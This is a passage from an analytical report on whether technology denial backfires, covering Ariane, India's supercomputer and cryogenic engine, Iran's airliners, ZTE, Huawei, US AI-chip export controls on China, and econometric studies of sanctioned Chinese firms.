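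ArianeGroup, which makes the Ariane rockets, writes in *The genesis of Ariane 1* that these terms gave Europe the impetus to build its own launcher, which ten countries approved on 31 July 1973. This account leaves out much of Europe's earlier work on rockets. European governments had spent the 1960s on a joint rocket, Europa, which never put a satellite into orbit. France did better alone with its small Diamant rocket, which succeeded on ten of its 12 flights. CNES (2014), the French space agency, says this experience allowed it to propose the larger launcher.

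*United States* (Sebesta, 1995), a history of transatlantic space cooperation, shows that European planners were already discussing a rocket called Europa III for 1978 by April 1970. Their governments disagreed over whether to pay for it. Belgium, France and West Germany were willing to finance long-term studies, while Britain wanted members to be free to choose between rockets and satellites. The American terms gave the French a strong argument. France then made its own design easier to accept by offering to carry most of the cost and the development risk. It asked its partners for 40 per cent, according to GPS Daily, and they dropped Europa III in favour of the French rocket.

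Ariane first flew in December 1979 and failed on two of its first five flights. *Satellite launch gives lift to Europe's space agency* (Echikson, 1983) reported that officials thought one more failure would have ended its chances of competing with the American space shuttle. The sixth flight succeeded. By the 1990s Ariane was launching more than half of the world's commercial satellites, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. American policy also helped, because the United States stopped using the shuttle for ordinary commercial launches after the Challenger disaster in 1986.

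Ariane is the best example of a refusal that contributed to a commercially successful rival. NASA's head, Thomas Paine, had warned senators in March 1970 that arbitrary restrictions on launches "could stimulate independent activities in Europe".

### India's supercomputers and rocket engines

In the 1980s India tried to buy supercomputers from the American company Cray for weather forecasting and research. The US government feared that Indian scientists would use them to design nuclear weapons and missiles, so it blocked the sale of the more powerful model India wanted but allowed the sale of a weaker one for forecasting. In 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing with about 300 million rupees for three years, and in 1991 the centre produced a supercomputer, the PARAM 8000.

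The designers linked many cheaper processors, each working on part of a problem, rather than copying Cray's fast, specialised ones. This suited some scientific calculations well but gave less advantage on tasks that were hard to divide. The processors came from the British company Inmos, and anyone could buy them. India had therefore got round the supercomputer controls with its own design, but it still depended on foreign chips. Goswami, in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, classes such controls as only moderately effective because targets can turn to countries that do not apply them.

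Rocket engines took much longer to develop. India's space agency, ISRO, wanted a cryogenic engine for the upper stage of a rocket that could launch heavy communications satellites. Cryogenic engines burn liquefied gases, usually hydrogen and oxygen. ISRO's interest dates to 1971, according to the Indian magazine Frontline. The agency closed its first project a few years later and concentrated on a different type of engine, for which France had supplied the technology. It resumed cryogenic studies in 1982, and by about 1988 it had tested a small engine and completed a project report for a much larger one.

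ISRO then decided to import the technology. It estimated that developing an engine from scratch would take about 15 years, and that buying the know-how would cut this to six. Japan refused, and the Indian government told parliament that it had not pursued American and French proposals because of their cost and export controls. In January 1991 ISRO agreed to pay the Soviet agency Glavkosmos 2.35 billion rupees for two complete stages and the technology to make more.

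The United States objected to the sale under the Missile Technology Control Regime, which it and six allies had set up in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles. According to an American statement kept by the Federation of American Scientists, all the regime's members considered the sale inconsistent with its guidelines. Cryogenic engines are poorly suited to missiles because their fuel is hard to store, but the Americans were more worried about the military uses of the know-how. In May 1992 they imposed two years of trade sanctions on both agencies. Russia, which had inherited the contract and badly needed money, gave up the technology transfer in 1993. In return it got a $400 million contract for the International Space Station and access to the commercial launch market. India received seven finished stages but not the know-how.

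In 1994 an Indian minister told parliament that India could make its own engines in four years. The Moscow Times' *India Boasts Capability* reported that the government had approved 3.35 billion rupees for the project, with testing due by the end of 1998. The Indian stage failed on its first flight in April 2010 and succeeded on 5 January 2014, about 15 years after the testing deadline.

The project took 20 years, five more than ISRO had once expected to need from scratch, even though ISRO now had Russian stages to study. According to The Space Review's *GSLV-D5 success* (2014), the success should have come two decades earlier. Frontline partly blames ISRO for neglecting its early work and for turning down a cheap French offer of a cryogenic engine in the 1970s. Being refused the technology delayed India and probably pushed it to finish its own engine. The seven Russian stages may have made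 the work less urgent, because ISRO could keep flying the rocket in the meantime.

### Iran's airliners

Iran has faced restrictions on buying aircraft and parts for most of the time since its 1979 revolution, and it still cannot make the airliners it cannot buy. The American rules also cover European aircraft, because these contain American components. OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, accuses the Iranian airline Mahan Air of supporting the Revolutionary Guards' foreign operations, and says that front companies have bought parts for the airline.

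Iran's airline fleet is old, though estimates of its age differ. The American Iranian Council's *Industry Spotlight* (2022) gives an average of 16.8 years for Iran Air's aircraft in September 2022, compared with 12.4 for American Airlines and eight for Qatar Airways. Other estimates for Iran's airlines as a whole exceed 25 years. The Washington Institute counted 156 of about 300 aircraft in use in 2019, and blamed a lack of spare parts for grounding the rest.

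Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, the United States committed to allow sales of airliners and parts to Iran, and Iranian airlines ordered hundreds of aircraft. Only 16 new ones arrived before the sanctions returned in 2018. The orders are good evidence that the sanctions kept the fleet old, though they do not prove that the airlines could have paid for everything they ordered.

It is harder to say how many deaths the restrictions caused. Air crashes killed more than 2,000 people in Iran between 1979 and 2023, according to the American Iranian Council's *Industry Spotlight* (2024). In the Los Angeles Times' *Iran's regulators seen as factor in crashes*, an accident investigator estimated that Iran accounted for about 10 per cent of the world's aircraft losses. But an Iranian official told the newspaper that he blamed most of the accidents on mismanagement by the country's aviation authorities.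 Old aircraft can also be safe. The Independent pointed out that British Airways was flying a 27-year-old jumbo jet to Delhi, with careful maintenance and ample funding.

Many of the crashes involved older Russian aircraft, which suggests another cause, though Iranian airlines had turned to Russian aircraft partly because sanctions kept them from buying Western ones. Bad regulation can also worsen the effect of sanctions, since a shortage of parts does most harm where inspectors let airlines cut corners. Separating these causes would require accident rates per flight, rather than total deaths, and a comparison with countries that had similar regulators but free access to parts.

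Iranian officials have also claimed that the industry coped well. *Iran Aviation Survives 4 Years of Sanctions without Incident* reported a statement by the head of the civil aviation authority that Iran had completed 6 million flights in nearly four years of renewed sanctions without an incident. That is more than 4,000 flights a day, or about 26 for each of the 156 aircraft in use in 2019, which makes sense only if the figure includes foreign aircraft crossing Iranian airspace. The safety claim is wrong, because an Iranian airliner overran a runway and stopped on a city street in January 2020.

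Iran tried to build a substitute by assembling a Ukrainian propeller airliner, the An-140, under licence, but it made only a small number. One crashed after taking off from Tehran in August 2014, killing about 40 people, and the government grounded the type.

### Why the success stories mislead

Most of the targeted countries that learned to make the technology themselves had a head start, and in several cases the supplier that later refused to help had provided part of it.

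| Target and technology | What the target already had | Time to a working replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, atomic bomb | Scientists from the Manhattan Project | 6 years from the McMahon Act |
| China, atomic bomb | A partly built, Soviet-designed industry | 4 years from the experts' departure |
| Europe, satellite launcher | The Europa and Diamant programmes | 6 years from approval to first flight |
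| India, supercomputer | Computer scientists and access to foreign chips | 3 years from the centre's founding |
| India, cryogenic stage | A small tested engine and a larger design | 20 years from project approval |
| Iran, airliners | Maintenance skills but no airliner industry | None since 1979 |

The successful projects also needed very few units. China needed one working device for its first test, and Ariane needed a handful of rockets a year. A determined government can pay almost any price for a few units, accept early failures and assign its best engineers to the work. An airliner maker has to build hundreds of aircraft at a competitive price, satisfy safety regulators and supply parts for decades. Makers of phones or computer chips face similar demands on a much larger scale. The nuclear, space and satellite-navigation cases are therefore weak evidence about mass-market industries.

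Survivorship bias, the error of judging only from cases that lasted long enough for people to notice them, distorts the record further. Suppose 20 governments are refused a technology and four build a replacement. If historians write about all four successes but only one of the 16 failures, readers will see four successes in five cases, when the true rate is one in five. Countries seldom commemorate abandoned projects as they do a first test or launch. Libya, for example, spent decades seeking nuclear weapons and gave up in 2003 without one. Goswami says in the Takshashila essay that nuclear controls have slowed the spread of weapons for decades, so even he does not expect every refusal to backfire.

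These cases prove that a determined state can sometimes replace what it has lost. They cannot show how often this happens, because they are not a random sample of refusals. They also do not show that refusal usually speeds up development. The Soviet withdrawal probably slowed China's atomic bomb, and India's engine arrived long after the Russian deal would have provided one. Difference-in-differences studies of many firms can come closer to an answer.

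The cases support a narrower claim, that foreign supply can weaken a domestic programme. ISRO shelved its early cryogenic work when it had a French engine to develop, and later chose a Soviet stage over the one it was designing. French officials worried in 1969 that joining NASA's next programme would use up the money for a European rocket. Paine told President Nixon that Europeans suspected NASA's offers of launches were "calculated to undermine support" for their own launcher. Refusal removes the foreign option, which strengthens the engineers and ministers who want to build at home. A government that wants to keep a rival industry from developing may sometimes do better to keep selling.

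## What happened to ZTE, Huawei and China's chip industry?

A company that sells phones or network equipment needs millions of foreign parts, and if it loses access to them, it can run out of money long before it learns to make its own. ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecoms network equipment, faced this danger in April 2018, and Huawei, the largest, faced it a year later. In October 2022 the United States began restricting supplies to China's advanced chip industry as a whole.

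### ZTE in 2018

In March 2017 ZTE admitted 380 breaches of American export rules. It had built telecoms networks in Iran with American equipment, shipped equipment to North Korea, and set up a team of employees to hide and destroy the evidence. It paid $892 million and accepted a seven-year ban on American supplies, which BIS suspended on condition that the company told the truth and broke no more rules.

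ZTE also assured the US government that it had disciplined the staff responsible, or soon would. In February 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for details. According to its *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order*, ZTE issued the promised letters of reprimand only about a month after that request, and all but one of the employees concerned had received their 2016 bonus. ZTE pleaded that a ban "would effectively destroy the Company", but BIS activated it on 15 April.

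ZTE bought up to 30 per cent of its components from the United States, according to TechRadar's *ZTE predicts return to profitability after difficult 2018* (2019). The rest were of little use without them. Meyer (2018) reported in *One of the World's Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations* that the company told investors on 9 May, 24 days after the order, that its main operations had ceased.

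Four days later President Trump tweeted that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business. "Too many jobs in China lost," he wrote (Marketplace, *With ZTE tweet, President Trump is executing a dramatic U-turn*, 2018). Under the June settlement, ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its entire board and senior leadership. For ten years it also had to employ a compliance team chosen by BIS, and a new ban was suspended for the same period. The law firm Thompson Hine (2018) dates the end of the original ban to 13 July, 89 days after it began.

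A settlement was possible because BIS was complaining about conduct that ZTE could change. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018) gives the purpose as modifying ZTE's behaviour, which makes this a case of coercion. The department could therefore restore supplies without giving up its aim. It could also still threaten to cut ZTE off again. "We still retain the power to shut them down again," Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said in an interview quoted in Fortune's *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018).

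Washington was also under pressure. Asia Times (2018) cited a Reuters report that Beijing had made action on ZTE a condition for continuing trade talks. Some American officials were dismayed, and one asked, "Why blink on this now?" The terms were harsh for ZTE, but the timing suggests the Chinese government's bargaining power helped save the company.

ZTE's sudden shutdown is unusually clear evidence of what a cut-off can do, because no other event in those weeks could plausibly have closed a company of that size. The annual accounts are harder to interpret. Telecompaper's *ZTE confirms FY loss of CNY 7 billion, sees return to profit* (2019) reports that revenue fell by 21 per cent in 2018, from 108.8 billion yuan to 85.5 billion. ZTE (2019) reported a loss of 6.98 billion yuan, but the fine alone was about 6.5 billion, so most of the loss reflects the settlement. Jiang (2019), in *China's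 ZTE Corp lost $1 billion in 2018, despite last quarter rebound*, reported that ZTE made a profit of 276 million yuan in the fourth quarter.

ZTE (2026) reported 2025 revenue of 133.9 billion yuan, well above the level before the ban. *从通信设备到AI算力，中兴通讯2026年前三季度实现营收1168亿元* (王, 2026) reports that in the first nine months of 2026 revenue rose another 16 per cent while profit fell 24 per cent, and that servers and other computing products made up 38 per cent of sales. This recovery does not show that ZTE learned to do without American suppliers, because the settlement restored its access to them.

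### Huawei loses its suppliers

Huawei was several times larger than ZTE. Its revenue grew 19.5 per cent in 2018 to 721.2 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *Huawei Reports Robust 2018 Revenue, Profit Growth* (2019). In May 2019 BIS put it on the Entity List, citing alleged breaches of the sanctions on Iran.

Google then stopped supplying its mobile services for new Huawei models. Huawei could still use the open-source core of the Android operating system, but its new phones came without Google's app store, maps and e-mail, or the background functions that many other apps need. Phones already on sale kept these services. European buyers noticed the loss, but Chinese buyers hardly did, because Google's services were already unavailable in China.

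Within days of the listing, the Commerce Department issued a temporary licence that let American firms keep supporting Huawei's existing networks and phones. It renewed this licence several times and let it lapse in August 2020. Some companies obtained individual licences, including the chip designer Qualcomm, which could sell processors to Huawei for phones without 5G. The government revoked several of these individual licences in 2024.

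The listing did not stop Huawei from getting the processors for its best phones. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designed them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured them, and they contained too little American content to fall under the ordinary export rules. In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American tools, and in August it added chips that other companies had designed. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September.

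In November 2020 Huawei sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, to a group of dealers and other investors. The sale let Honor buy parts that Huawei couldn't, and within two years it was among the best-selling brands in China. Honor had started with Huawei's designs and many of Huawei's staff, so its recovery is good evidence that Huawei's phone sales collapsed because it couldn't get chips, not because customers had lost interest.

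The table gives Huawei's results as it reported them each year, in billions of yuan.

| Year | Revenue | Revenue from consumer devices | Research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721.2 | 348.9 | 101.5 |
| 2019 | 858.8 | 467.3 | 131.7 |
| 2020 | 891.4 | 482.9 | 141.9 |
| 2021 | 636.8 | 243.4 | 142.7 |
| 2022 | 642.3 | 214.5 | 161.5 |
| 2023 | 704.2 | 251.5 | 164.7 |
| 2024 | 862.1 | 339.0 | 179.7 |
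| 2025 | 880.9 | 344.5 | 192.3 |

Huawei's sales kept growing for more than a year after the United States added it to the Entity List, helped by stockpiled parts and loyal customers in China. They fell by 29 per cent in 2021, the first full year without chips from TSMC. The sale of Honor accounts for part of this drop, and several governments were excluding Huawei from their 5G networks at the same time. But device revenue halved, which is hard to explain without the loss of chips.

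Huawei's share of the world phone market rose from 14.7 per cent in 2018 to 17.6 per cent in 2019, according to the research firm IDC. By 2021 it was no longer among the five largest makers. In China its share fell from about 38 per cent in 2019 to about 16 per cent in 2025, but the earlier figure includes Honor, so the comparison exaggerates the decline.

### How far Huawei recovered

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a processor from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Few people in Washington had expected SMIC to make such a chip in quantity so soon. Huawei's device sales rose by more than a third in 2024, and in 2025 it was again the top phone seller in China, although the market was shrinking, according to eNCA's *Huawei reports slowing revenue growth in 2025* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 the market shrank by another 15.4 per cent from a year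 earlier while Huawei grew, according to IDC data in TechNode's *Huawei grows as China's smartphone shipments fall 15.4% in third quarter* (2026).

Huawei replaced Android with its own operating system, HarmonyOS. Early versions could run Android apps, but version 5, released in 2024, could not, so developers had to write for it separately. By the end of 2025, more than 36 million devices were running version 5 or 6, and Huawei's store offered over 350,000 apps and services, according to TechNode (2026). That is enough for a working alternative inside China, but the number of devices is small for a company that shipped some 240 million phones in 2019 alone.

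Huawei's revenue in 2025 was still below its 2020 record, which Reuters' *Huawei 2025 Revenue Growth Barely a Tenth of 2024* (2026) links to the continuing loss of advanced chips and Android. Device revenue was 29 per cent lower than in 2020, and phone sales outside China never returned to their earlier level. If total revenue had grown by 5 per cent a year after 2020, it would have reached about 1,140 billion yuan in 2025, nearly 30 per cent more than Huawei earned. That rate is only an illustration, but it is modest for a firm that had been growing at almost 20 per cent a year.

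Independence has also been expensive for Huawei. Huawei (2026) reports that it spent 14.1 per cent of its revenue on research and development in 2018 and 21.8 per cent in 2025. In the first half of 2026 the share was 26 per cent, and net profit fell by 36 per cent to 23.8 billion yuan. Yicai Global's *Huawei's First-Half Profit Falls 36% Amid Record R&D Spending* (2026) attributes the fall mainly to this spending and rising component costs. Some of the money may produce better products, but some pays for recreating things that Huawei used to buy.

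The US government never offered Huawei a settlement like ZTE's. In 2021 American prosecutors reached a deal with Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, over the Iranian business that had been the official reason for the company's listing. The export controls stayed in place, and by then they were clearly meant to deny Huawei technology.

### Controls on a whole industry

The US controls of 7 October 2022 applied to China as a whole. They blocked sales of the most powerful AI chips and of machines for making advanced chips. They also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce such chips, so American engineers who had been installing and servicing equipment there had to leave. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think-tank, describes the controls as the United States weaponising its dominance over supply-chain chokepoints.

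Some of those chokepoints were abroad. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and the Dutch government had never let it ship one to China. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan added controls on other chipmaking equipment. In December 2024 the United States restricted more machines, as well as high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need (CSIS, *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*). The United States also withheld chip-design software for a few weeks in 2025, during a dispute that involved Chinese rare earths. CoCom's lists had grown in the same way, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* warns that such growth weakens enforcement and encourages defection.

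Controls on chipmaking machines mostly tightened, but policy on finished AI chips alternated between tightening and loosening. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, designed a series of chips to stay within the limits in force at the time.

| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Blocks Nvidia's A100 and H100 | Nvidia sells the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips |
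| October 2023 | Blocks the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designs the H20, which calculates more slowly |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Nvidia writes off billions of dollars of stock |
| July 2025 | Agrees to license the H20 | Beijing discourages firms from buying it |
| January 2026 | Opens a route for the more powerful H200 | Beijing holds up imports, and Nvidia later stops shipping |

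The permitted chips were good enough to train good models. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied on the H800 for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). The internet company Tencent trained a large model, Hunyuan-Large, on H20s. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, examined the model's published code and found several techniques for getting more out of weak hardware, including activating only part of the model for each input, storing numbers less precisely and spreading the model's data across many chips. The H20 also has more memory than the common version of the H100, which helps with large models. *Whack-a-Chip* concludes that controls based on hardware thresholds are futile, but its evidence doesn't establish that. Tencent's success shows that a good model was possible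 on H20s, not what the company would have trained with as many H100s as it could afford.

The decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China gave up part of the original aim. Under the January 2026 rule, the United States would license sales case by case, charge a 25 per cent tariff and cap shipments of each chip to China at half the number already bought for American use. CNAS (2026), a Washington think-tank, found that only the H200 and one chip from Nvidia's rival AMD fitted the terms. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that even capped sales would greatly improve China's capabilities. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that other analysts feared the sales would use up production capacity that American customers needed.

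China itself held up many of the chips. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back* that Beijing urged firms to buy domestic products and withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong, and that Nvidia stopped shipping H200s despite holding some American licences. Part of China's shortage of foreign chips since 2025 has therefore been its own government's choice, and attributing the whole shortage to Washington would overstate the effect of the American controls.

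### How restricted chips still reached Chinese firms

Gupta and his co-authors write that Chinese companies regularly bought ahead when they expected a new restriction. They also cite reports of dealers buying restricted chips through foreign companies or on the black market, and of listed Chinese firms renting them through a cloud provider.

Smuggling is hard to measure because everyone involved conceals it. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be roughly a million chips.

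Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because Taiwan records the next country a server goes to, while China records the country that made it, so a legal server shipped through Malaysia produces the same mismatch. Prices are better evidence, since servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth about $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far more than ordinary servers cost. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. Their total for China also relies on private data that the firm sells to subscribers, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

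Renting chips abroad was legal for most Chinese companies and became a major source of supply. One analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues estimates that overseas data centres provide about 30 per cent of Chinese firms' AI computing power. The Institute for Progress, a think-tank, had expected this capacity to grow from the equivalent of a million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. By February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* had noted the contradiction between reopening H200 sales and the growing interest in Congress in restricting remote access.

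The rule of November 2026 was meant to close this gap. It sets licence requirements for data centres that serve Chinese companies and for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, though American companies operating in those countries are exempt. According to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the rule also formally rescinded the Biden administration's worldwide licensing rule, which the Commerce Department had declined to enforce since early 2025. Between early 2025 and the new rule, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. Even now, according to Nanos and colleagues, a Chinese company may lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from China.

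### Chips, machines and models in 2026

Chinese chipmakers are selling everything they can make. SMIC is running at 98 per cent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest domestic chips, according to an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues. Nvidia still had 55 per cent of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said it had about 95 per cent before the controls. He said this while arguing for permission to sell in China, but domestic suppliers have clearly gained substantial market share.

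Output depends heavily on yield, the proportion of chips on each silicon wafer that work. Companies keep yields secret, so public figures are outside estimates, and they soon go out of date. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's leading AI chips was close to 40 per cent, double that of a year earlier. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

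Much of the difficulty comes from the lack of EUV machines. Without them, SMIC has to print each fine layer in several passes with older equipment, which costs more and leaves more room for defects. Chipmakers name each generation of their processes in nanometres, with lower numbers for newer ones. TSMC began mass production at 7 nanometres in 2018, while SMIC's 7-nanometre chips reached Huawei's phones in 2023. TSMC had moved on to 2 nanometres by the end of 2025. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine but had not yet made working chips with it.

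The gap in AI models is much smaller. The research group Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. In November, Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) described Chinese labs as "creeping ever closer" to their American rivals.

A short lag between Chinese and American models does not prove that the chip controls failed, because labs can make up for scarce chips in other ways. One is distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, so that American computing power indirectly improves a Chinese model. A chip shortage may also limit how many customers a company can serve, or how many experiments it can run, before it affects the quality of its best model. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026),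 an article in the state-run Global Times, cites a CNBC report that tighter chip controls and limits on distillation could widen the gap through 2027.

Companies expect the November rule to hurt them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that reduced access to computing power could delay a future model and "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba said it might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. Bankers paused a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. These warnings and postponements came in the first days of the rule, and managers have reason to lower investors' expectations early. Still, the reactions suggest that rented chips had been making up for much of what the earlier controls took away.

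### Lost years or stronger suppliers?

One view is that the controls have set China back by years. Its best chip factory is several generations behind TSMC, and its AI companies wait for domestic chips and were renting chips abroad that they could not buy at home. Another view is that the controls gave Huawei, SMIC and Chinese toolmakers customers they could never have won from foreign rivals. Lewis takes the second view in *H200*. He argues that heavy-handed controls since the 1980s have repeatedly damaged American industry while officials underestimated what other countries could develop, and that the United States would do better to capture the Chinese market.

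Both can be true, since a protected industry can grow fast and still supply worse chips than its customers could have imported. The disagreement is partly about the time frame, because denial may look successful in 2026 but mistaken in 2035 if Chinese suppliers catch up and then compete abroad.

It is also unclear how China's chip industry would have developed without the controls. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced ambitious self-sufficiency targets in 2015, well before any of these controls, so some of the growth in domestic chipmaking would have happened anyway. The release of ChatGPT, a month after the October 2022 controls, raised demand for AI chips everywhere, which distorts any before-and-after comparison.

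Jin and colleagues tried to get round this by comparing countries. They counted how often developers "forked" openly available projects for language models, meaning they copied the code to build on it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project among those associated with China and by 0.012 among those associated with the United States, a difference of 0.131. Chinese research also moved towards methods that save computing power. These findings are consistent with the idea that the controls pushed Chinese developers towards technology that nobody could withdraw. However, Chinese firms had other reasons to favour open models, including the wish to win foreign users, and the study shows only an association. Studies of listed companies have larger samples but face similar problems.

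Better evidence would come from comparing the computing power that Chinese factories add each year with what Chinese firms would have bought abroad, measured by performance as well as the number of chips. Investment plans from before 2022 would also help. If factories for advanced chips grew much faster than planned, while those for older chips, which faced fewer restrictions, grew as planned, the controls probably caused some of the difference. Sales outside China would be useful too, because customers there can choose Nvidia, whereas a Chinese buyer of a Huawei chip may have had no alternative.

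The November 2026 rule may provide another comparison. An analyst at Maybank, a Malaysian bank, told Kok and colleagues that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba are the best protected because they invested early in their own data centres, while start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax will have to rent from their rivals. If the start-ups' new models kept pace with those of the large companies before the rule but fall behind during 2027, that would suggest that losing foreign computing power harmed the start-ups. It would be less clear how much China as a whole had lost, because the large companies might have taken over the start-ups' customers and engineers.

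## What do statistical studies of Chinese firms find?

Huawei and ZTE were too large and too politically important to represent the average Chinese manufacturer, so economists have compared hundreds, and sometimes thousands, of companies affected by American controls with unaffected ones. The results suggest that companies on the Entity List shrink. Economists disagree about whether the controls lead Chinese companies to do more research, and some of their findings on patents conflict.

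### How the comparisons work

Most of these studies use difference-in-differences. Suppose the United States restricts a component, and 100 Chinese companies that import it go from 24 patent applications a year before the restriction to 60 a few years later. Over the same period, 100 similar companies that import an unrestricted component go from 24 to 50. Filings rose by 36 in the first group and by 26 in the second, so the estimated effect is ten extra applications a year. That is 42 per cent of the 24 applications the first group filed before the restriction, but only 20 per cent of the 50 it would have filed without it. Because patenting in China is growing fast, the percentage depends heavily on which baseline a study uses.

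Researchers usually judge whether the two groups would have changed alike without the cut-off by checking whether they followed similar trends in earlier years. Even if the earlier trends were similar, something other than the cut-off could have made the groups diverge afterwards.

Companies were added to the Entity List in different years, which creates another difficulty. A simple calculation may compare a company listed in 2020 with one listed in 2018. If the 2018 company is still shrinking, the 2020 company's losses will look too small. Several studies avoid this with a method devised by the econometricians Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna, which compares each listed company only with companies that were not on the list at the time.

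### The 2007 rule on dual-use goods

In June 2007 BIS began to require licences for certain dual-use goods if the American exporter knew or should have known that they were for military use in China. The draft rule had covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 after considering how useful each was to the military, how much of it American companies exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese manufacturers that had imported any of the 59 remaining products with those that had imported dropped products but none of the 59. The study covers about 10,000 companies between 2000 and 2013.

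The affected companies' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent. They did not make up for this by buying more from other countries, and their imports of these goods from all sources fell by 55.4 per cent. Compared with levels before 2007, their research spending rose by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. Patents related to the controlled products rose by 65.1 per cent and patents on other subjects by 41.6 per cent. Sales fell by only about 3 per cent, so most companies evidently found ways to manage without the missing goods.

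The fall in imports is surprisingly large for a rule that left civilian trade free. Liu and colleagues explain that American exporters, especially smaller ones, found it hard to tell which customers had military ties and avoided doubtful sales. The method may also exaggerate the fall. The comparison companies were defined as those that had bought none of the 59 products before 2007, so their imports could only stay at zero or rise. A separate comparison of products rather than companies also pointed to a decline, but only three of its six estimates were statistically significant, even by a lenient standard.

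The patent percentages start from very low levels. In an average year before 2007, 12 per cent of the companies applied for a patent of any kind, and 2 per cent applied for one related to controlled products. The rule raised these shares by 2.8 and 1.1 percentage points. The figure for research spending is also fragile, because about two-thirds of the companies had reported none, and the mathematical scale that Liu and colleagues used to handle these zeros gives a lot of weight to companies that start spending.

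Other methods gave different results. With companies matched more closely on size, growth and earlier research, the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant, although patents still increased. With another method, which needs complete records for every company, research spending rose significantly but total patents did not. Only the increase in patents related to controlled products appeared with every method. This is good evidence that some companies tried to replace what they had lost, but it comes from a small minority of companies.

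### Companies on the Entity List shrink

The 2007 rule left companies free to buy most other American goods, but an Entity List entry usually covers everything under American jurisdiction. For most listed Chinese companies, BIS presumes it will refuse a licence. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) estimated how a listing affects a company's accounts. All three work for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They searched a commercial database for the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list and found enough data on 149 companies.

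On average, listing reduced revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent, total assets by 36 per cent and cash by about half. The loss of revenue grew from 35 per cent after one year to 82 per cent after five, though only companies listed before 2020 had accounts covering the five years after listing. Revenue fell fastest among makers of electronics and computers.

The Entity List restricts what a company can buy, so it is not obvious why sales should fall this much. Albertson and colleagues suggest that products may get worse without American parts, customers may see a listed company as a risk, or the company may be unable to make enough to fill its orders. They cannot separate these explanations with their data.

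They found no significant change in profit or in the ratios that measure a company's ability to pay its debts, and concluded that listing does not, on average, force companies out of business. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than for the one about size. The sample included only companies with at least three years of accounts after listing, so it excluded any that closed within two years. The database also doesn't distinguish companies that closed from those that stopped reporting.

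The figures may also overstate the commercial damage. If a group moves contracts from a listed company to an unlisted affiliate, the listed company's revenue falls sharply while the group's may barely change. Albertson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe companies created for this purpose. The listed companies in their sample averaged about 640 employees, and a business of that size can probably move its contracts more easily than Huawei could.

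### Do listed companies do more research?

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that listing raised research intensity among publicly traded manufacturers by 16.58 per cent in the following year. Research intensity is research spending divided by a measure of company size, such as assets or revenue, so it can rise either because a company spends more on research or because it shrinks.

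In *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, Hayakawa and Yang (2025) examined the two parts of this ratio separately. They matched publicly traded companies on productivity, capital per worker, state ownership and subsidies, using data from 2015 to 2022. Research spending did not change significantly in the year of listing, but total assets fell by about 6 per cent. If a company's research budget stays the same while its assets fall by 6 per cent, its research intensity rises by 6.4 per cent.

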